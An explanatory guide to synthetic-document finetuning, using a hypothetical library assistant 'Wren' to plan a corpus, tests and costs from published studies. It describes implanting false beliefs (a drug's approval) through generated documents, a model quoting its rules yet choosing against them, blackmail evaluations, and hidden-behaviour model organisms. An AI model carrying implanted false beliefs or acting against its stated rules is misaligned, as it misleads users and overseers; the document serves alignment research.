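A shortage of text probably doesn't explain OpenAI's result, although OpenAI raises the possibility. OpenAI trained its model on about eight times as many tokens as Li and colleagues used, and nearly as many as the 500 million in the late-training version of the Tice experiment.

The best-supported explanation is that OpenAI's model never saw examples of itself behaving well. Li and colleagues found documents much less effective without the conversations, and Google DeepMind's most consistent gains came from conversations. Examples inside the documents also matter. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, documents about the Charter raised Gemma 3 12B's Charter choices from 22 to 65 per cent when half of them contained worked examples, but only to 37 per cent when they contained descriptions alone. OpenAI's stories showed AIs acting well, but as characters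 in a plot, and no later training showed the model behaving similarly when replying to a user.

Later training probably also contributed. In the Charter experiments, replacing the example assignments with reinforcement learning on the same task cut the benefit of the documents from a reported 34 per cent to 8 per cent. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the Charter word for word, used it to narrow the choice, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Ordinary finetuning can also weaken what a model has learned if the training examples don't use it. In another test, models read about an invented programming language, "Python 4", and were then trained on programs that used only four of its eight main rules. GLM's use of those four rose from 76 to 91 per cent, while its use of the others fell from 75 to 50 per cent.

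Reinforcement learning doesn't always erase the effect, though. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on documents about its constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and its behaviour improved even on tests very unlike the training text. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* cites their work as evidence that such gains can persist through later reinforcement learning. Because their training text included stories, their result is also evidence against blaming OpenAI's use of fiction.

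The evidence on whether it matters whom the text describes is weaker. Li and colleagues' documents and Google DeepMind's were about the model being trained, while OpenAI's sample story is about a fictional AI monitor in a data centre. But stories about other AIs were enough to change how Tice and colleagues' models answered as "an AI assistant". In the Charter experiments, only putting the full rules in the prompt made a significant difference; reminding the model that it was an AI dispatcher or telling it to follow the Charter by name did not.

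Li and colleagues' comparison of specs is good evidence that including reasons in the documents helps. But reasons can't be the whole answer, because the stories OpenAI used also gave the AI's reasons for rejecting the bad option.

### Comparisons that would separate these explanations

The studies used different models, documents, later training and tests, so comparing them can't isolate a cause. Wren's developer could run a better comparison by training copies of one base model on the same number of tokens each time.

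| Possible cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Variety | Varied documents about Wren, or paraphrases of one account with the same content |
| Whom the text describes | Documents about Wren, or the same documents with another assistant's name |
| What the text contains | Explanations of Wren's candour, or stories in which it admits doubt |
| Demonstrations | Each of these with and without the same 500 example conversations |
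| Later training | Each copy before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding |

Two more copies, one without any documents and one with only the conversations, would make it possible to calculate I, the extra effect of combining documents and conversations. Every copy should answer questions about the trait and questions that call for it. Each should also take a general ability test, to check whether a change in behaviour is really the result of damage to the model.

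The base model can't be too small. Gemma 3 4B learned to assign crews, but up to 50 million tokens of documents about the Charter had no effect on its choices. A failure in a model of that size would be weak evidence about a larger one.

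## Turning a persona document into a training corpus

Suppose Wren's developer has a persona document that fits on one page. Without its introduction, it comes down to five sentences:

1. Wren says so when it is unsure.
2. Wren keeps its answers short.
3. Wren never tells one reader what another has borrowed.
4. Wren points people to the person or record that can settle a question.
5. Wren corrects its mistakes as soon as it notices them.

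The table gives one way to turn this page into a training corpus and the finding that supports each step. Some findings come from ablations, experiments that change one part of a method and keep the rest the same. Others are the judgement of people who got a method to work after changing several things at once.

| Step | Finding behind it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Split the page into claims | Google DeepMind generated each scenario from a single part of its traits document | Judgement |
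| Add reasons | Li and colleagues' models misused rules less when the spec explained them | Ablation, on behaviour |
| Add limits | Google DeepMind's best traits document explained when to set a trait aside | Judgement |
| List situations and consequences | Lampinen and colleagues' models did better once the text stated what followed from it | Ablation, on facts |
| Choose document types | Slocum and colleagues' varied documents helped more than paraphrases in practical tasks | Ablation, on facts |
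| Write, with worked examples in half the documents | Gemma followed the Charter more often after reading worked examples | Ablation, on behaviour |
| Critique and revise once | One round of revision strengthened belief, and a second didn't | Ablation, on facts |
| Mix in ordinary web text | Models brought up the trained subject less often | Ablation, on facts |
| Add example conversations | Documents and conversations together reduced harmful actions the most | Ablation, on behaviour |

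Splitting the page takes thought because a single sentence can leave several details unspecified. The sentence about doubt, for example, leaves mostly open whether Wren tells the user without being asked, says which part is doubtful, still gives its best guess, and does all this in the same reply. If the developer doesn't specify these details, the model that writes the documents will fill them in, possibly differently each time.

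### One weak sentence, rewritten

Here is a fuller treatment of the sentence about doubt.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Wren says so when it is unsure. |
| Other word order | When Wren is unsure of an answer, it says so. |
| Reason | People order records and plan journeys around Wren's answers, so a wrong date can cost them a day. |
| Limit | Wren mentions a doubt if it could change what the user does next. |
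| A case where it applies | A man asks when the paper mill closed. Wren has found two dates, so it gives 1911 as the likelier one and mentions 1913. |
| A case where it doesn't | A woman asks when the library shuts on Saturday. Wren has the current hours and replies "Four o'clock." |
| A conflict with brevity | A mason wants only the year the mill closed, to carve on a stone that afternoon. Wren replies "Probably 1911, but one source has 1913." |
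| Consequence | If Wren gave a date without a warning, it was probably fairly confident of it. |

The corpus should explain the conflict between brevity and candour as well as give an example of it. Wren's developer might write that a short answer can leave out background, but not a doubt that would change what the mason carves. An example alone doesn't show why candour took priority, so the model may learn that brevity never matters.

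The limits are probably best written as things Wren does. "Wren gives the closing time plainly" is safer than "Wren doesn't hedge about closing times", because the second version still associates Wren with hedging. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* cites evidence that models learn imperfectly from documents containing negations. Its prompts for documents about the Charter never named the rival rule to deny it.

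### How "if X then Y" becomes "always Y"

Google DeepMind's team suspects that a traits document should be holistic, covering what the traits are, how they fit together and when they give way, but they didn't test this separately. If every document demonstrates a trait, a model could easily learn to overdo it, as one did when it asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?"

Suppose that Wren has no reason to admit doubt in a share q of the documents. A model that ignores the situation can do no better than predict an admission of doubt at its overall rate, 1 − q. Its average loss on that prediction is

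H(q) = −(1 − q) log(1 − q) − q log q

A model that checks the situation can bring this loss close to zero, so H(q) is roughly what the model gains by checking. If q is 0, it gains nothing, and "always admit doubt" fits the documents as well as the intended rule. If q is 0.02, the gain is 0.10. If a third of the documents show Wren answering plainly, it is 0.64. (Real documents contain other clues, so this is only a sketch.)

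If every plain answer comes in an email about opening hours, the model can learn to associate plain answers with emails rather than with Wren knowing the answer. The developer should therefore use the same document types for cases where the trait applies and cases where it doesn't.

Documents also need to make the reason for any exception clear. In one version of the Charter experiments, a tenth of the example assignments went to the Charter's crew instead of the cheapest, another tenth went to the cheapest crew instead of the Charter's, and the rest were consistent with both following the Charter and saving money. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* reports that this mixture removed most of the benefit of the documents. A document that shows Wren confidently guessing a date, but doesn't explain why, could have a similar effect.

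Over-expression can also reach finished products, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes. OpenAI trained its models to offer a "Nerdy" personality with a reward that happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. The reward applied only when the model was given the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own outputs as training data then reinforced the habit.

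A reward caused the problem, not a set of documents, so we can't tell from this case how common the problem is after training on descriptions. The case does show that a trait can appear outside the conditions in which a developer trained it. If Wren's developer plans to reuse Wren's replies as training data, it would be sensible to count the warnings in them first.

### A sample plan

The numbers below are illustrative. They assume four claims for each trait and 50 situations for each claim, which makes 200 situations per trait. The developer pairs each situation with 20 document types and asks for two documents from each pair:

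200 × 20 × 2 = 8,000 documents per trait

At 500 tokens each, that is 4 million tokens.

| Content | Situations | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trait applies | 80 | 3,200 | 1.6 million |
| The trait doesn't apply | 60 | 2,400 | 1.2 million |
| The trait conflicts with another | 40 | 1,600 | 0.8 million |
| Reasons and consequences | 20 | 800 | 0.4 million |
| Total for one trait | 200 | 8,000 | 4 million |
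| Total for five traits | 1,000 | 40,000 | 20 million |

Eight thousand documents is only a starting point. It falls within the range where Slocum and colleagues' model began to treat a claim as true, but their experiments tested facts rather than traits. No one has measured what share of the documents should cover cases where a trait doesn't apply. Some pairings will be silly, such as a conference abstract about Saturday opening hours, and the developer should replace them.

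One document in each pair should contain a worked example and the other a description. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* illustrates the difference with two memos about the same tie-break rule. The descriptive memo explains when the rule matters and how staff should correct a mistake. The worked memo lists four crews that tied on the earlier rules, with 4, 3, 2 and 1 deferrals, and awards the run to the crew with 4. For Wren, the worked document might report what the man asked about the mill and how Wren replied, while the descriptive one might have a librarian explain how Wren handles doubtful dates.

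The plan also needs example conversations for every trait, perhaps 500 each. The Charter had seven rules for choosing a crew, and in one experiment the example assignments depended on only five of them. Models learned those five fully with or without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised the GLM model's score from 19 to 53 per cent and a 27-billion-weight Gemma model's from 26 to 37 per cent. Wren's developer therefore shouldn't assume that examples of candour and brevity will also make Wren discreet about borrowers.

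Google DeepMind's team checked prompts for these conversations by first letting a model reply without seeing the trait. If the reply was full of platitudes, they could change the prompt to demand more engagement with the details. They then put the trait in the model's instructions, had it write and refine a better reply, and removed the instructions before training. They also tried training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The results were sometimes slightly better, but training was harder to keep stable, and they concluded it wasn't worth it.

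### What the documents cost

Generating the text is the cheap part. Wren's 20 million tokens would cost about $80, or a fifth of a cent per document, at the price Slocum and colleagues paid for Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025.

Revising with a better model would quickly become the largest generation expense. If that model cost five times as much per token, rewriting every document once would add $400, not including the cost of input tokens. The developer could instead revise a few hundred documents, correct the prompts that produced the worst ones, and then pay to revise the full set.

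### Bringing up the subject where it doesn't belong

A model trained on 40,000 documents about one subject tends to mention it too often. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and won unanimous approval. The model then brought up Relyvrio when asked how the US regulator evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases, and even when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. In Wren's case, a user who asks for a good detective novel might get a remark about the reliability of parish registers.

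The team told models that they had recently been trained on false information and asked what it was. The models sometimes named the implanted subject, but they named it about as often when the team asked for *true* information instead. They therefore seem to name the subject because it is salient, not because they disbelieve what they learned about it.

The team tried several remedies. They give the results as charts, so the table shows only the direction of each effect.

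| Change to the training | Unwanted mentions | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Add ordinary web text, one page per document | Fewer | Little affected |
| Add web text, and start each document with a tag that the loss ignores | Fewer still | Little affected |
| Use the tag without the web text | More than with both | Not the main problem |
| Use both, but include the tag in the loss | Not the main problem | Weaker |
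| Use 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 | Far fewer | Weaker |
| Penalize changes to the model's predictions on web text | Fewer, but less effective than the tag | Slightly weaker |

The tag is the same short marker at the start of every document. The loss excludes the tag, so the model isn't trained to write it, but the model still learns that the text after the tag is usually about the claim. Users never type the tag, so the model is less likely to raise the subject with them. Even with both remedies, models mentioned the subject somewhat more than before training.

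Adding web text is an easy choice for Wren, and would bring the corpus to about 40 million tokens if the pages were as long as the documents. The tag is riskier, because the model needs to recall a fact only when someone asks about it, but has to show candour unprompted in ordinary conversations. If the model associates Wren's habits with the tag, it may show them less when the tag is absent. The developer could train one copy with the tag and one without, then compare how each answers questions about dates.

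### Traces on unrelated text

A model's internal states can carry traces of its training subject even when the model doesn't mention it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested how much these traces reveal about the training. An AI agent that received information about the traces and could send each model five prompts identified the broad purpose of the training for 91 per cent of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

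The study suggests that these traces are a form of overfitting. If every document is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, the researchers removed the trace from the model's internal state. If δ is the average change caused by finetuning, the edited state is

h′ = P h_base + (I − P) h_tuned, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

The matrix P picks out the part of a state that lies along δ. The edit restores that part to its value in the original model and leaves the rest of the finetuned state unchanged. This worsened predictions on the finetuning documents in all three models tested. In two of them, it improved predictions on ordinary text, as expected under the overfitting explanation. The third model, Gemma, had changed so much that the result on ordinary text was hard to interpret.

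Mixing in web text helps here too. Adding one web page for every ten documents made the traces much weaker. At one page per document, the agent's average grade was no higher than the grade for naming the broad topic. In a Llama model with a billion weights, one page per ten documents removed the traces but also reduced belief in the implanted facts. That belief fell less in the other two models. All three models were very small, so the best ratio for Wren could be different.

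Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, probably because it covers so many subjects. Wren's corpus would be in between. Its traits vary, but almost every document involves a library, so a trace might have more to do with libraries than with candour. The developer could set some of the documents in other places where people might use Wren, such as a school or a local history society.

### Losing other abilities

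Training on documents often damaged the general abilities of Google DeepMind's models. The team advises starting from a model with no chat training, which has no chat skills to lose, but this advice is based on judgement rather than an ablation.

The generated conversations caused a related problem. None of them used tools, and training on them sometimes made the model worse at using tools. The team got better results by mixing the new conversations with the model's usual chat data than by training on the new ones alone afterwards. Their later models did about as well as the baseline on general chat and coding tests.

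There is some disagreement about how common such damage is. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (Tan, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) argues that several published models trained to have a character or a hidden behaviour act abnormally in other ways. A reply to the paper calls most of the evidence weak. But in the same discussion, someone warns that when they finetuned all the weights of Qwen3-32B on replies with the reasoning left blank, they couldn't stop the model from losing its ability to reason. If Wren reasons in writing before it replies, its example conversations should probably include that reasoning.

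More careful training may avoid the damage. In the comments on Apollo Research's *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, one developer reports that a model acts on what it learned from documents and is as capable as a copy that wasn't trained on them. The method took more effort and computation than training a small adapter.

### Testing Wren

The developer should set aside the test questions before writing any documents. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on prompts very similar to a blackmail test reduced blackmail on that test but didn't improve results on a separate alignment assessment. This is why the examples above use a paper mill instead of the chapel bell in the test question. A good answer about the bell is better evidence that Wren has learned the trait if the corpus never mentions chapel bells.

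| What to test | Example | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | Complete "Wren says so when it is" | "unsure" |
| A reworded question | What does Wren do if it can't be certain? | It tells the user |
| A consequence | Wren gave a date without a warning. Was it confident? | Probably |
| Behaviour | When did the chapel get its bell? | A guess, labelled as one |
| A limit | What time do you close on Saturday? | The time, with no warning |
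| A conflict | Give me the year of the bell, nothing else. | A short answer that keeps the doubt |
| Salience | Can you recommend a detective novel? | A novel, with nothing about candour |
| General ability | Ordinary coding, tool and reasoning tasks | No worse than before |

Each test needs many questions like the example. With 200 questions for each of two copies, and pass rates near 50 per cent, the margin of error on the difference between them is about

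1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.10

or 10 percentage points. Twenty questions would give a margin of about 31 points, which is too wide to be of much use.

For comparison, the developer should give the same tests to a copy trained on the same web text and ordinary conversations but on nothing about Wren, both with and without the one-page document in its prompt. Some tests should last several turns, with a user who grows impatient or insists on a different date. Google DeepMind's team found that single-question tests miss some failures, such as a model that changes its answer as soon as the user objects.

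Wren's mistakes suggest how to change the corpus. If Wren can explain its candour but still guesses confidently about the bell, the developer should add worked examples and conversations before generating more descriptions. If it attaches a warning to the Saturday closing time, the corpus probably needs more cases where Wren simply knows the answer. If it talks about candour to someone who wants a novel, the easiest fix to try is adding web text or using fewer documents about Wren.
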